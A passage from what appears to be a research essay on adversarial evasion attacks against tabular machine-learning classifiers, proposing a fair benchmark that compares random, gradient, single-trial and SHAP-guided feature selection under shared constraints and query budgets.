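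The success rates can't be ranked against each other because the studies used different data, constraints and limits. For example, FIGA's 13% refers to finished web pages, while CAPGD's result refers to altered rows. Djilani and colleagues tested CAA and CAPGD because these attacks subsumed the others available and came with prepared datasets and constraints. They didn't test any attack guided by SHAP, so their results don't show how one would have compared on the same rows.

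The families also overlap more than the table shows. Chung and Han's attack uses SHAP to choose a few features and PGD to change them, multiplying the gradient by a mask of zeros and ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues list an earlier gradient attack that uses the same kind of mask but takes it from constraints.

### A fair test

A fair test would let attackers differ only in how they choose features. They would all start with the same correctly classified rows, the same constraints and the same list of fields they can change. Some of the data would have rules linking fields, such as instalment = amount / term. For loans, the list would include the amount and the term, and software would recalculate the instalment after each change. Attackers would rank only the fields on the list, so none would choose a field they can't change, such as age.

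Each attacker would then choose three fields and test the same five alternative values for each, alone and in combination. With the option to leave a field unchanged, this gives 6³ − 1 = 215 altered rows. The test needs at least these ways of choosing the fields:

- **At random**, repeated with different random numbers.
- **By gradient**, multiplied by the furthest allowed change. A black-box attacker would have to estimate the gradient and pay for the queries.
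- **By single trials**, which measure the best score that each field can reach on its own. This is the more useful control for trees.
- **By SHAP**, with the method and number of background rows stated.

A search attack such as MOEVA should also be run on the same rows, using its own method of changing them, to show how many rows it succeeds on where the simpler attacks fail. Another control should change the chosen fields by random amounts within the same limits, like the noise test described earlier.

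The total number of queries has to include those used to rank the fields. With a limit of 1,000 queries, an attacker who uses 41 on a quick SHAP pass has 959 left, enough to test four sets of three fields, the same number as an attacker who chooses fields at random. If SHAP takes 4,100 queries, the attacker who chooses at random can test about 20 sets with the queries the other needs to rank the fields and test one set. The experiment should report results at several limits, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000, because a ranking that takes many queries may help only when the limit is high.

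A comparison should also report a separate result with free explanations, for services that supply them. Later studies cannot make such comparisons if query counts are missing. Oksuz and colleagues could not compare the copying attack Autolycus with an older method on breast cancer data because the older study did not report its number of queries.

The test should compare valid success rates, with the same denominator for every attacker. If the system has a detector, a row should count as a success only if it also passes the detector. Because all the attackers work on the same rows, the analysis can focus on the rows where their results differ. Suppose that, out of 500 rows, the SHAP attacker alone succeeds on 60 and the random attacker alone on 40. The difference is 20 rows, or 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 7.9 points. This interval covers only the uncertainty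 from the choice of rows, so the test should also retrain the targets on different splits of the data, as *Cutpurse* does.

If choosing features by SHAP works better than choosing them at random, but no better than using the gradient or testing features one at a time, then ranking features helps the attacker but doesn't require an explanation. If SHAP wins only when the work of computing explanations isn't counted, the main risk comes from services that return explanations and from attackers who have a good surrogate model. SHAP would have an advantage of its own if it still beat all three alternatives with that work counted.
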